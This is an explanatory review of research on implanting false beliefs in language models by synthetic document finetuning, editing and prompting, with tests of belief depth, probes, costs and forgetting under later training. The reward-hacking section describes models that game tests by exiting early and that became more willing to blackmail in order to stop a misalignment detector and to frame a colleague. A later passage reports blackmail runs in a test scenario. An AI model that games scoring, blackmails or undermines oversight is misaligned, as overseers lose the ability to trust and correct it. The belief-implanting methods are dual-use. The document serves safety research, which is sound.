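| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Reports of particular events | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
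| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Nothing in the training data | The December 2024 uprising against Assad failed |

The researchers implanted each claim separately in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct by three methods: the best of 20 persuasive prompts, AlphaEdit, and SDF. They scored each model by the share of its unambiguous answers that fit the false version better than the true one. Excluding ambiguous answers can make a method look more effective than it is. If 10 of 100 answers fit the false version, 2 fit the true one and 88 fit neither, the score is 10/12, or 83%.

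Prompting and SDF both did well on generality, though they scored lower on egregious claims. AlphaEdit mostly failed. Training sometimes affected distant topics, as when a model trained on cubic gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Another invented claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices set by the Fibonacci sequence, an effect supposedly discovered by a Dr Elena Marconi. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, the SDF model built this effect into the code and cited Dr Marconi's research. The prompted model also used the claim in this task, so generality alone does not distinguish the two methods.

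Robustness to challenge does distinguish the SDF model from the prompted one. Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment, with 59% against, but the implanted story has it passing by 52% to 48%. When the researchers warned the models about false fine-tuning, the prompted model reported the real result and the SDF model repeated the false one. Asked to find the error in a passage containing the false result, the SDF model made a muddled objection about a six-week abortion ban and again said that the amendment had passed. Prompted models also backed down more often in debate, although the published Kansas debates are a fairly gentle test, because the opponent mostly argues that the story is incoherent when a narrow win for an amendment is coherent.

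SDF was much less effective at instilling egregious claims. The model that used cubic gravity to solve physics problems could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Neither SDF nor prompting produced much belief in the egregious claims in tests that put full descriptions of the true and false versions side by side. Adding the persuasive prompt to an SDF model lowered its belief in them further.

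Other kinds of pressure had less effect than one might expect. Surrounding a question with up to ten irrelevant, provocative clauses made no difference. When the researchers cited outside facts that contradicted a claim, SDF models usually accepted both with a vague explanation, often saying the matter needed a nuanced understanding.

When Slocum and colleagues simulated a web search that returned the true description, the SDF models' belief in the false one fell substantially. But when the search returned the false description to the original Llama, its belief in the true one fell to a similar extent for most kinds of claim. The implanted facts were therefore about as easy to overturn as ordinary ones, which is evidence of depth under the definition of belief depth. This susceptibility would still be a problem for a developer who wanted an agent with web access to keep a false belief.

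The effects of training on documents don't always spread this far. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports an experiment that used SDF to train models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the sentiment of answers to direct questions, but not answers to loosely related questions or behaviour on downstream tasks. The effects of the paper's political training also faded with distance in meaning, but they still reached a gender-bias task. The researchers conclude that training on stated preferences carries over to action more readily than training on facts does.

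The choice of tests may account for part of the disagreement. Slocum and colleagues chose tasks where the taught claim affects the right answer, such as writing code for baking a cake, which needs a temperature. Facts about factory farming don't determine an action in the same way, since a model could accept all of them and still give a recipe for roast chicken. If teaching those facts has no downstream effect, the model may have learned them shallowly, or it may have learned them well without forming a related preference.

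### Why single-sentence edits do not carry a story

AlphaEdit failed on nearly everything in these experiments, and the reason lies in what it edits. It starts with causal tracing, a search for the layer whose activations matter most to the model's existing answer. It then changes one weight matrix W in that layer, looking for a change Δ that satisfies two conditions:

(W + Δ)k = v

ΔK₀ = 0

Here k is the activation for the subject of the fact, the key in the key-value picture given earlier, and v is the value that makes the model output the new answer. The columns of K₀ are activations from text that the edit should not affect, which Slocum and colleagues collected from 20,000 Wikipedia samples. The second condition means the edited matrix gives the same output as before for all of these activations.

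In two dimensions, suppose that every column of K₀ lies along (1, 0) and that the subject's key is (0.6, 0.8). To leave the protected text undisturbed, the change can act only on the key's second component, so it has to be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as strong as it would be for a unit key along (0, 1).

AlphaEdit suits a fact such as the capital of France, where subject and answer are both a word or two long. A universe context is much longer, so Slocum and colleagues split each one into clauses and had Claude rewrite every clause as a subject, an old answer and a new answer. "The optimal temperature for cake baking" works reasonably well as a subject, but the Kansas vote is harder. If the subject is only "the amendment", the edit doesn't specify which amendment it concerns, so the model can't connect it with the other edits. Adding the state, the year and the topic makes the key noisy, because the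 key is the activation at the subject's last token, which also carries information about all the words before it. The new value then ends up attached to one particular phrasing.

Editing the models with increasing numbers of rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve the results. Edited models often learned one aspect or consequence of a story without the rest.

A list of replacements also leaves out most of the connections between the facts in a story. An edit that changes 350°F to 450°F contains nothing about how long ovens last, whereas an invented oven manual might discuss both on the same page. These results show that splitting a story into short factual associations loses such connections, but they don't show that AlphaEdit is bad at editing the short associations it was designed for.

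### Longer reasoning

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which can reveal that a belief conflicts with other things they have learned. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant six claims, including the cake claim, in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Two claims were egregious, two were subtle and two were about events before the cutoff.

They lengthened the model's reasoning in four ways. They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps, requested increasingly rigorous analysis, told the model to think aloud for anywhere from five seconds to a working day, or forced an exact number of reasoning tokens by cutting off long reasoning and preventing the model from stopping early. In every case they told the model to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether that knowledge contradicted other facts.

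None of these methods consistently reduced belief. In one example, the model wrote that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. The model changed position partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. These changes were usually from the false version to the true one on egregious claims, but from true to false on more plausible claims.

This result is only limited evidence of depth. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens, roughly two pages of text, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. They suspect that current training for reasoning gives models little practice in questioning firmly held beliefs. If so, the result may reflect how this model reasons as much as how well it learned the claims, and a model trained to check its premises could behave differently.

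### Reading belief from the activations

The standard truth probe from the first section is a test that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Its training examples concern which category a thing belongs to, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant, and have nothing to do with the implanted claims. According to Slocum and colleagues, if the probe is often wrong about whether the implanted claims are true, this suggests that the model believes them.

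Both SDF and prompting produced a high rate of such mistakes, except on the most egregious claims. But the prompted models abandoned the same claims under mild pressure, so the standard probe seems to detect what a model is treating as true in the current conversation, which may not be what it would maintain in another. When the researchers added the warning about false fine-tuning and ran the probe again, the rate of mistakes fell more for prompting than for SDF.

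A stricter test is to look for any direction in activation space that exposes the implanted falsehoods. The researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20 false claims and 20 true ones together, using the same document pipeline for both. They also included 20 subjects it hadn't been trained on. They fitted a linear probe to the model's activations on 59 of the 60 subjects, labelling each statement by whether it was actually true, and tested the probe on the remaining subject. This adversarial probe can use any property that marks implanted falsehoods as false, as long as it also labels real facts as true.

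The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but among those implanted with SDF, it missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Slocum and colleagues describe the missed claims as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. That may be slightly too strong, since a probe trained on more subjects might find a direction that this one did not.

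They also warn that a model may represent a claim differently from ordinary facts without disbelieving it. Suppose activations had just two coordinates, truth and surprise, with an ordinary fact at (1, 0), an ordinary falsehood at (−1, 0) and the implanted 450°F claim at (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, −2) would give the fact a score of 1 and both the falsehood and the 450°F claim a score of −1. The model represents the claim as fully true, so the probe separates it from the fact only by detecting surprise.

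The 20 true implanted claims control for part of this problem, because a probe that merely detected synthetic training documents would label them false too. When the researchers left these true claims out of the probe's training data, it caught more of the claims about events before the cutoff, though it still mostly missed two. SDF therefore leaves traces of synthetic training. The true claims can't control for a property found mainly in the false claims. Surprise is plausibly such a property, since false claims tend to be odder than true ones.

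To see what the adversarial probe was using, the researchers turned to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few features chosen from a very large dictionary. Each feature j has a direction dⱼ, so its contribution to a probe with direction w can be scored as

sⱼ = w · dⱼ

A positive score means that the feature pushes the probe towards "true". Among the 20 features with the largest scores in either direction, one for false geographical and historical statements scored −0.36 and one for conspiracy theories scored −0.29, as one would expect of a probe for truth. But a feature for things being statistically or socially normal scored 0.34, and one for cautious or traditional choices scored 0.31. The synthetic documents contain words of surprise far more often than web text does, which fits the idea that the probe exploits a quirk of how Claude wrote them.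 If so, training on documents that treat a claim as unremarkable should leave less for the probe to detect.

A feature for hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling round the moon, scored −0.26, which suggests that the model represents some implanted claims somewhat like "what if" questions. This might be harmless too, but it looks more like incomplete belief than the extra adjectives expressing surprise do.

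### Is the model playing a part?

A model trained on 40,000 documents describing a world where cakes bake at 450°F may have learned only to play the role of someone from that world. It would then write the same oven code, and defend the same temperature in a debate, as a model that believed the claim. On this view, the behavioural tests measure how well the model plays the role, and its original belief is unchanged.

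In reply, Slocum and colleagues built such an actor by giving the original Llama a false universe context and telling it to pretend that the contents were true. It scored well on open questions and on multiple-choice questions offering the true and false versions, so high scores on those two tests are poor evidence of belief. But when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, it scored badly, while the SDF models' scores fell only slightly under similar instructions.

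The researchers also created scenarios where the false answer would cause harm. Llama is trained to avoid causing harm, so a model that is only pretending should drop the false answer there sooner than one that believes it. The pretending model did drop it much more often than the SDF model on subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff. As the earlier result showed, training on chats with an explicit instruction to pretend also left no belief once the instruction was removed. Training on the documents evidently does not teach the model to play a part, at least not one labelled as such.

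This answers the simple version of the objection, but the two models aren't quite comparable. The pretending model has an instruction to pretend in its prompt, which conflicts with the order to scrutinise its beliefs. An SDF model has no such instruction to set aside. If training had given it an unlabelled role that applied everywhere, "say what you actually believe" wouldn't single out that role as something to drop. The harm test is also imperfect, because models sometimes stay in a fictional role even when it leads to harmful output. The gap reported in that test doesn't extend to egregious claims, so it offers little reassurance about the cake example.

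A role that held in every conversation, under every challenge and even when it conflicted with the model's other aims would be hard to distinguish from a belief in the sense used here. In practice, researchers can only test situations they have thought of. Ordinary question-and-answer tests, for example, don't check whether the role holds after further training.

### Reward hacking and "Shallow Beliefs"

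Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is scored. For example, a model asked to write a program might make the program exit before any tests run, so that none can fail. Models that learn to do this during reinforcement learning can also misbehave in unrelated ways, such as cooperating with malicious users or trying to undermine oversight. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They can often prevent it with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in its training prompts that hacking is acceptable in this case.

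Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether a belief implanted beforehand could replace that prompt. They generated about 56,000 documents, some 200 million tokens, describing a world where developers had come to value reward hacking as a way to find and fix flaws. One is an invented *Scientific American* essay from 2035. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the documents, using about ten times as many synthetic tokens as Slocum and colleagues used for one claim.

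The training worked by the usual behavioural tests. The trained model expressed the new view of reward hacking more often than the original model did when asked directly, in related tasks, in debate and when told that its fine-tuning was false. It also judged examples of hacked code more favourably, whether the researchers presented the code as its own or as another model's. Most of these tests counted ambiguous answers against belief, so the scoring was stricter than in the original framework. The experiment didn't use probes, so it didn't test the model's internal representations.

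The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect test cases, using a prompt that described two ways to cheat. They measured misalignment as the average of ten scores between 0 and 1. Eight came from an automated auditor that put the model through 101 scenarios. The ninth measured whether the model would use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that could detect misalignment, and the tenth measured whether it would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

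The documents made the outcome worse. The final scores of the document-trained models that learned to hack ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs. Without the documents, the range was 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs. A permutation test gives p = 0.008, the smallest value possible with so few runs. By contrast, inoculation prompting prevented the spread when the researchers used it on the original model in the same environment.

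Part of the difference came from training on the documents, which had already raised the blackmail score from about 0 to about 0.9 before reinforcement learning began. The researchers could not fully explain this rise, and critics have called that type of scenario unrealistic. Excluding the blackmail score shows more clearly what the hacking added.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
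|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

After the researchers repaired the flaws in the environment, the document-trained model could not learn to hack and reached only 0.334. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from learning to hack, not from reinforcement learning in general.

The implanted view did affect the model's behaviour in one way. The document-trained model learned to hack faster, with nearly every run doing so after 10 to 15 steps. One would expect this from a model that had read about the techniques and described them favourably. Learning to hack still changed its behaviour elsewhere, even though it approved of hacking.

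Jose and Stastny explain this by distinguishing new associations from existing ones. Pretraining presumably links reward hacking with bad behaviour in general, and their documents had to break that link. As a control, they wrote about 19,000 documents saying that models which hack also favour consequentialist ethics, the view that only outcomes matter morally. The original Llama showed no such link, and learning to hack barely changed its ethical reasoning. When it was trained on the documents before learning to hack, it gave consequentialist reasons substantially more often. Training on the documents alone did not have this effect.

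The control shows that SDF can influence how a model generalises from later training, but not why the first attempt failed. Jose and Stastny suggest that their documents strengthened the association between hacking and misalignment instead of weakening it. That would resemble negation neglect, since documents arguing that hacking is compatible with good behaviour repeatedly mention the two together.

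The content of the documents may also be a problem. The published example praises systems that find a loophole and report it, but the reinforcement learning teaches the model to exploit loopholes without reporting them, which is bad behaviour by that example's standards. The model judged its own hacked code favourably, which is evidence against this explanation, but a corpus about unreported hacking would be a fairer test. The experiment also used only one model, one environment and LoRA, and 200 million tokens is very little compared with the pretraining that formed the original association.

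Even with these doubts, the result weakens the case for using belief depth to predict how a model will learn. Robustness tests measure whether a model's answers stay the same under pressure, but later training acts on all the connections in the weights, including those that never showed in the answers. A developer who implants a belief to shape later training would need to run a small version of that training on a copy of the model and measure what changes.

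## What it costs to teach a concept by training

Trying out a belief on a copy of a model is practical only if teaching the belief is cheap. Teaching a single claim is cheap, since writing the documents and training a large open model on them costs roughly $100. The method becomes expensive when a developer teaches many concepts, because they must pay for new documents, computation and tests each time.

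### The bill for one claim

Slocum and colleagues' standard corpus has 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens per claim. Generating it costs about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they used for most experiments, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. That is $4 or $0.80 per million tokens of finished text. At the same rates, the 200 million tokens that Jose and Stastny used to change a model's view of reward hacking would cost $800 or $160.

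These figures don't include the researcher's time. Mistakes in the universe context carry over into every document, so it makes sense to generate a few, read them and correct the context before paying for the rest. Language models also tend to reuse the same few invented names and phrases across thousands of documents, and a developer who notices this only at the end has to pay to generate the corpus again.

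A common rule of thumb gives the computation for training:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its predictions, and working out the gradients takes about twice as much again. The standard recipe adds an equal number of ordinary web documents. If these have the same average length, D is 40 million, and for a model with 70 billion weights

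C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹

An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If training achieves 40% of that, the run would take 42,000 seconds on one chip, or about 12 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, it costs about $35. The weights alone take up 140 gigabytes, so the model needs several chips, and eight would finish the run in about an hour and a half.

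This estimate could be too high, because LoRA doesn't need gradients for the frozen weights, which brings the factor of 6 down to about 4 and the time to about 8 GPU-hours. It could also be too low, because Slocum and colleagues typically trained on batches of only eight documents, which may leave the GPUs idle much of the time. Anything from 8 to 30 GPU-hours seems plausible, so the computation costs about as much as the documents.

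A prompt requires no training, but the model has to process it in every conversation. Reading a prompt takes about 2N operations per token, so a 1,000-token prompt takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations on the same model. Training therefore uses as much computation as reading that prompt in 120,000 conversations. A research team may never run that many, but a public assistant could do so quickly. Software that stores the computation for a fixed prompt reduces the work of reading it further. For most experiments, prompting therefore takes less computation, and the reason to train is to instill a deeper belief.

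Testing takes few tokens but a lot of work. Sutradhar and Roger tested generality with 22 questions for each of their 25 test facts, which makes 550 answers. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per answer, that is about half a million tokens, plus whatever the judging model reads and writes. Someone has to write questions that depend on each fact, describe the true and false versions for the judge, and check a sample of its decisions. A developer also has to check whether the training damaged anything else. Sutradhar and Roger found no clear loss on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, but these tests can miss other damage. For example, an assistant trained on plain documents may no longer end its replies cleanly.

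### Cheaper ways to teach one claim

A developer can cut costs by using fewer documents, fewer passes over them (epochs) or smaller trained matrices. The table scales the costs above in proportion and assumes an equal amount of web text in every run. The results are from Slocum and colleagues.

| Recipe | Cost of documents (Haiku) | Training operations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 documents, rank 64, one epoch | $80 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | Strong belief in most claims |
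| 10,000 documents, one epoch | $20 | 0.4 × 10¹⁹ | Strong belief in plausible claims on direct questions, weaker on egregious claims |
| 2,000 documents, 20 epochs | $4 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | Little change for plausible claims, a loss for egregious ones |
| 40,000 documents, rank 1, ten epochs | $80 | 17 × 10¹⁹ | Strong belief |

Repeating a small corpus saves only the work of writing documents, because the number of training steps stays the same. Slocum and colleagues could use substantially fewer unique documents for the more plausible claims without weakening the model's belief. For one egregious claim, the model's belief, measured with open questions, fell from 80% to 50% when they used 2,000 documents instead of 40,000. This is probably because new documents can address conflicting knowledge that the repeated ones don't cover.

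Saving $76 is trivial for one claim, but it matters to a developer who is teaching hundreds of claims or wants a more expensive model to write the documents. A small corpus still needs variety, so a developer who cuts the number of documents should keep the range of document types.

Lowering the LoRA rank leaves fewer numbers to train but hardly changes the computation per token, because each token still has to pass through all the frozen weights, forward and backward. Rank 1 needed about ten epochs to produce a strong belief, which multiplied the training computation by about ten. Slocum and colleagues tried it because a very small change to the weights might be easier to inspect. A developer who only wants to teach a belief with little computation has no reason to use rank 1.

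### What more text buys

Experiments on teaching a model a small collection of texts show more precisely how learning grows with the amount of synthetic text. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) used 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, and 4,609 four-choice questions about them. Llama 3 8B answered 39.5% of the questions correctly without seeing the texts (guessing would give 25%). Training it on the texts themselves lowered its score. The researchers suggest that so much narrow text may harm the model's general command of English, and that one wording of each fact teaches little, as in the biography experiments.

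Their method, EntiGraph, produces varied text by combining the entities in an article. A language model first lists the entities, such as people, places and ideas, then writes about how a given pair or triple of them is related in the article. Twenty entities give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, each a subject for a different text. GPT-4 Turbo produced 455 million tokens this way, 350 times as many as the source contained. After two epochs of training on these tokens, with some ordinary pretraining text mixed in, Llama answered 56.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 51.3% for GPT-4 without the articles.

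Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens. Each doubling of the corpus added about the same number of percentage points, so each further point required more tokens than the one before. Simple paraphrases of the articles improved accuracy more slowly, and the researchers stopped generating them at 38 million tokens.

EntiGraph is not meant to add information to the source, so it may seem odd that more of its output keeps helping. The researchers explain this with a toy model in which a learner memorises only the relations it reads. A source might connect A with B in one place and B with C in another without ever connecting A with C. A generated text about A and C states that relation, along with others on the path between them. Some relations lie on many such paths and come up often, while others come up rarely. In simplified form, after t generated texts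 the learner knows a share

K(t) = 1 − Σₖ wₖ(1 − qₖ)ᵗ

where wₖ is the share of relations in group k and qₖ is the chance that one text covers a given relation in that group. Suppose there are three equal groups with chances of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The learner knows 25% of the relations after 10 texts, 58% after 100, 88% after 1,000 and nearly all of them after 10,000. For a while each tenfold increase adds about 30 points, and then the gains run out. The toy model therefore predicts that the logarithmic trend will level off, although it had not done so at 455 million tokens.

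This corpus would cost about $1,800 at the Haiku rate, though it was generated with GPT-4 Turbo, a more expensive model. It used 1.7 million tokens for each of 265 articles, while Slocum and colleagues used 20 million for one claim. The comparison is rough, because most of what the articles taught was new to the model, whereas a false claim has to displace existing knowledge. The model was also tested on the articles with multiple-choice questions, while tests of belief depth require more than picking the right option.

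A cheaper model can write the texts. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the writer, a model about as capable as the one being trained. Accuracy was lower at each corpus size but rose at the same rate, and with 334 million tokens it passed GPT-4's score. This is good evidence that the gains don't come from copying a stronger model's knowledge. On a logarithmic trend, a constant gap in accuracy means that the cheaper writer must produce a constant multiple of the tokens to match the more expensive one. It therefore saves money only if its price advantage, after paying for the extra training, is larger than that multiple.

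Machine-written text also contains errors. The researchers checked 150 sentences from the GPT-4 corpus and judged about half subjective. The source supported 94% of the rest. An error rate of about 6% may be tolerable for teaching a model the general content of a library, but less so for teaching it medical or legal facts.

The method has also worked on technical material, though with a smaller gain. Yang generated 32 million synthetic tokens from 15 Coursera lecture transcripts containing 124,000 tokens, and training on them raised accuracy on exam questions from 48.3% to 53.9%. Models trained on the smallest corpora often failed to give their answers in the required format, so the published curve omits those corpora.

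Retrieval software, which finds relevant passages and places them in the prompt, can improve a model's answers more than training does. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, retrieval raised the untrained model's score by 20.9 points to 60.4%, while training raised it by 16.7 points. Using both gave 62.6%. If the documents are available when someone asks the question, retrieval is the cheaper first choice, and training adds only a little to it.

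### One model for many claims

The developer incurs all these costs again to teach something else. By the estimates above, teaching the 24 claims that Slocum and colleagues tested would take about $1,900 for documents and 280 GPU-hours for training. Teaching a concept in midtraining is even more expensive, because the developer has to repeat post-training for every version of the corpus.

With prompt-conditioned SDF, Sutradhar and Roger try to train a model only once, using the masked blocks of facts described earlier. Each block is a tag in the system prompt, where the developer writes a new fact at test time. They trained their main model, Qwen3-8B, on 497,460 documents about 1,025 facts, with 29,280 chat examples to preserve its normal behaviour. When they trained on documents alone, the model often asserted false facts even with no tag present.

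An answer counts as belief only if it follows the false fact and never mentions the tag or the prompt as the source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Sutradhar and Roger describe the growth as roughly log-linear. Most of it comes from the first 100 facts, and each of the next two tenfold increases in the number of facts adds about 0.1.

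The larger runs also used more documents and more training steps, which might explain part of the rise. A separate experiment suggests that the number of facts matters independently. With 40 facts and 500 documents per fact (20,000 in total), the belief rate was only 0.32, though the test facts were different.

The training and test facts came from the same generator, which may have inflated the results. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000. On the researchers' own facts, it rose from 0.54 to 0.76 over the same range.

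For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 models on one fact each. The prompt-conditioned model nearly matched these on questions about consequences and on Fermi estimates. On practical tasks, it cited the prompt much more often. It also did worse on events after the knowledge cutoff, because it tended to attribute unfamiliar facts to the prompt.

The prompt-conditioned model's beliefs were also weaker under pressure. In one test, a user asks whether the model is sure, then says that authoritative references contradict it. The prompt-conditioned model still gave the false fact at the end of 47% of conversations. The single-fact models did so more often, and the original model did so in fewer than 1%.

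#### Training on the test

To reduce the citations, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for following the fact without naming the prompt. This raised belief rates on several tests and brought the share of conversations in which the model held out to 55%. But the reward is nearly the same as the measure of belief. The researchers themselves warn that a model can earn it by no longer mentioning the tag, whether or not anything else has changed. In one discarded run, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 while writing almost no reasoning.

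The researchers therefore examined the activations with a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a middle-layer activation makes the model more likely to produce. For each layer, they fit a matrix J so that Jh approximates the effect of an activation h at the final layer. The model's output step then converts Jh into a score for each token. They counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens meant something like "false" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

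At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such tokens for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The prompt-conditioned model averaged 0.013 and 0.010, so the lens showed almost no sign that this model was treating the false facts as false. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave much the same result.

This is weaker evidence of belief than it looks. The training also reduced the signal for untagged false statements in the system prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so it may partly weaken the model's reaction to falsehoods in that position. Before reinforcement learning, the readings also didn't predict which facts the model would maintain when challenged. Like the standard truth probe, the lens may show only what the model accepts for the current conversation.

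#### When it pays

The break-even point depends on the number of documents. If a shared model uses F training facts with d documents each, and a single-fact model uses 10,000 documents, as in these experiments, the shared model needs fewer documents once a developer wants more than

n = Fd / 10,000

claims. The runs that produced the belief rates above used 100 documents per fact. With 100 facts, that makes 10,000 documents, so the model with a belief rate of 0.65 needs no more documents than one single-fact model and is ahead from the second claim. With 10,000 facts, it makes a million documents, and the model with a rate of 0.86 breaks even at 100 claims. The main model, with its larger number of documents per fact, breaks even at about 50. Against the 40,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues used per claim, these last two figures fall to 25 and about 12.

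The calculation leaves out the cost of the chat examples, the reinforcement learning and the work of inventing thousands of facts. It also treats the two kinds of belief as interchangeable. The shared model is much cheaper for a developer who wants to try many claims quickly and can accept beliefs that the model often abandons when someone argues against them. A separate run is still worth paying for when the model needs to keep believing one claim under that kind of challenge.

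It is also unclear whether the saving extends to stronger models. With Qwen3.6-27B, the share of answers that followed the fact rose to about 0.9, but the share that did so without citing the prompt stayed at or below 0.2. In an early trial on this larger model, after reinforcement learning, Sutradhar and Roger used the tag to say that a blackmail test was a real deployment. The model blackmailed in 8 of 120 runs, compared with 13 of 120 both when the same statement was in the ordinary system prompt and when there was no statement, so the extra training had no measurable benefit for that purpose.

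## Whether the concept survives later training

Durability, or how much of a concept remains after further training on other data, is separate from belief depth. A model could defend the 450°F claim in every debate and still lose it after training on a few thousand customer-service chats.

To measure durability, a researcher scores the concept, trains the model on a fixed amount of unrelated data and scores it again. The later training may shift the score for reasons that have nothing to do with the concept, so the measurement needs a control model that never learned the concept but gets the same later training. If s is the taught model's score and c the control's,

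retention = (s_after − c_after) / (s_before − c_before)

Suppose the taught model gives 450°F in 90% of its answers before the later training and 60% after it, while the control gives it in 2% both times. Subtracting the control's rate leaves 88% before and 58% after, so retention is 58/88, or about 66%. This figure means little unless the researcher also reports the amount and kind of later training.

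### Suppression and erasure

A lower score can mean that the model has stopped outputting the concept but its activations still encode it, or that they no longer encode it either. Luo, Lee and colleagues found that these two kinds of forgetting happen at very different speeds (*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, 2026).

The researchers worked mainly with an artificial grammar because they needed a language whose rules they knew completely. The grammar builds each sequence from one symbol, doubling the number of symbols at each of four levels to produce 16 tokens. Every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, six in the main experiment. The researchers trained small transformers on this language until the models treated the alternatives as synonyms. They then continued training on sequences that used only three of the six. The other three never appeared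 in the new data, but nothing in it contradicted them.

For example, a model might be trained on recipes that give the oven setting as either 450°F or gas mark 8, and then only on recipes in Fahrenheit. It will soon stop writing gas marks, but it may still be able to interpret them.

In the experiment, the share of missing expansions in the models' output fell quickly from half to almost nothing. The researchers also replaced an expansion in the context with one of its missing synonyms and measured the similarity of the model's activations before and after. The similarity stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more training steps, then fell. Until it fell, the models could still use the missing expansions in a text to predict what came next.

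The difference in speed comes from the gradient. Every batch lacks the missing expansions, so every batch pushes their probability down, and the pushes add up. No batch pushes consistently for or against the ability to read them. The weights behind that ability move only because of noise, the random variation between one batch and the next. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, however large or small the gradient is. After t steps, a weight has therefore moved by about

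ηt if the pushes agree, and η√t if they are random.

The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second, so cutting the learning rate to a tenth should make suppression take ten times as many steps and erasure a hundred times as many. Luo and colleagues trained at three learning rates and found both patterns. When they changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of expansions that were already improbable, the representation still decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression was not the cause. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the decay, while ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, could make it happen sooner.

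Suppression also took longer for more abstract rules. The time grew roughly as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of expansions kept and ℓ is the level of the rule, counting up from the tokens. When three expansions are kept, a rule at the top level takes about five times as long to disappear from the output as one at the bottom. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the weaker correlation between a single token and symbols at higher levels, but their derivation strictly holds only for the lowest level.

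The researchers repeated the test with natural language, pretraining an eight-layer transformer on English and French passages and then fine-tuning it on English alone. The model almost stopped producing French well before the hundredth step, but its ability to represent coherent French began to fail only after that. When they put French back into the training data before this ability began to fail, the model recovered French immediately. When they put it back later, the model relearned French much more slowly. English and Turkish, which share far less structure, gave a similar result.

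A concept that seems gone may therefore still be in the weights. Researchers can test this directly through relearning, by giving the taught model and a control the same small set of documents about the concept and comparing how quickly each learns it. If the taught model needs far fewer documents, later training only suppressed the concept. A developer can then restore it with little training, but one who wanted it removed has not succeeded, even though the model's answers no longer show it.

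This may not hold for implanted claims. About half of the bilingual model's pretraining included French, while an implanted claim is taught with a few thousand to tens of thousands of documents, so its representation may be easier to disturb. The later data in these experiments was also a narrower version of the earlier data. Training on new grammar rules produced a more complicated pattern of forgetting and relearning. In the largest models tested, versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, the two speeds were distinct only in some cases.

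### Capacity, learning rate and replay

Later training does not have to cause much forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, so the remedy they test is to include earlier data in the loss.

L = L_new + λ L_replay

L_new is the usual loss on the new data, L_replay is computed on text like the old data, and λ sets how strongly training protects the old behaviour. The replay term can be the ordinary next-token loss or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a frozen copy of the original model. The KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token and is zero when they match.

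The original training text is often secret or unavailable, but a language model can generate a substitute. In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million weights learned in turn to add, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000. With plain training, it lost the earlier skills each time it learned a new one. When it also trained on examples of the old tasks that it had generated itself, it forgot nothing. The method also works on models already trained as assistants. Given only the marker that opens a document, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote text resembling its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. Marek and colleagues taught this model Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and the KL penalty on such samples almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

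The Llama pretraining data is not public, so the researchers also tried replaying text from another model's corpus. With the KL penalty as the replay loss, this text worked as well as the self-generated text, but with the next-token loss it caused more forgetting than no replay. This is probably because the next-token loss trains the model to imitate the unfamiliar corpus, while the KL penalty only trains it to preserve its existing predictions about that text.

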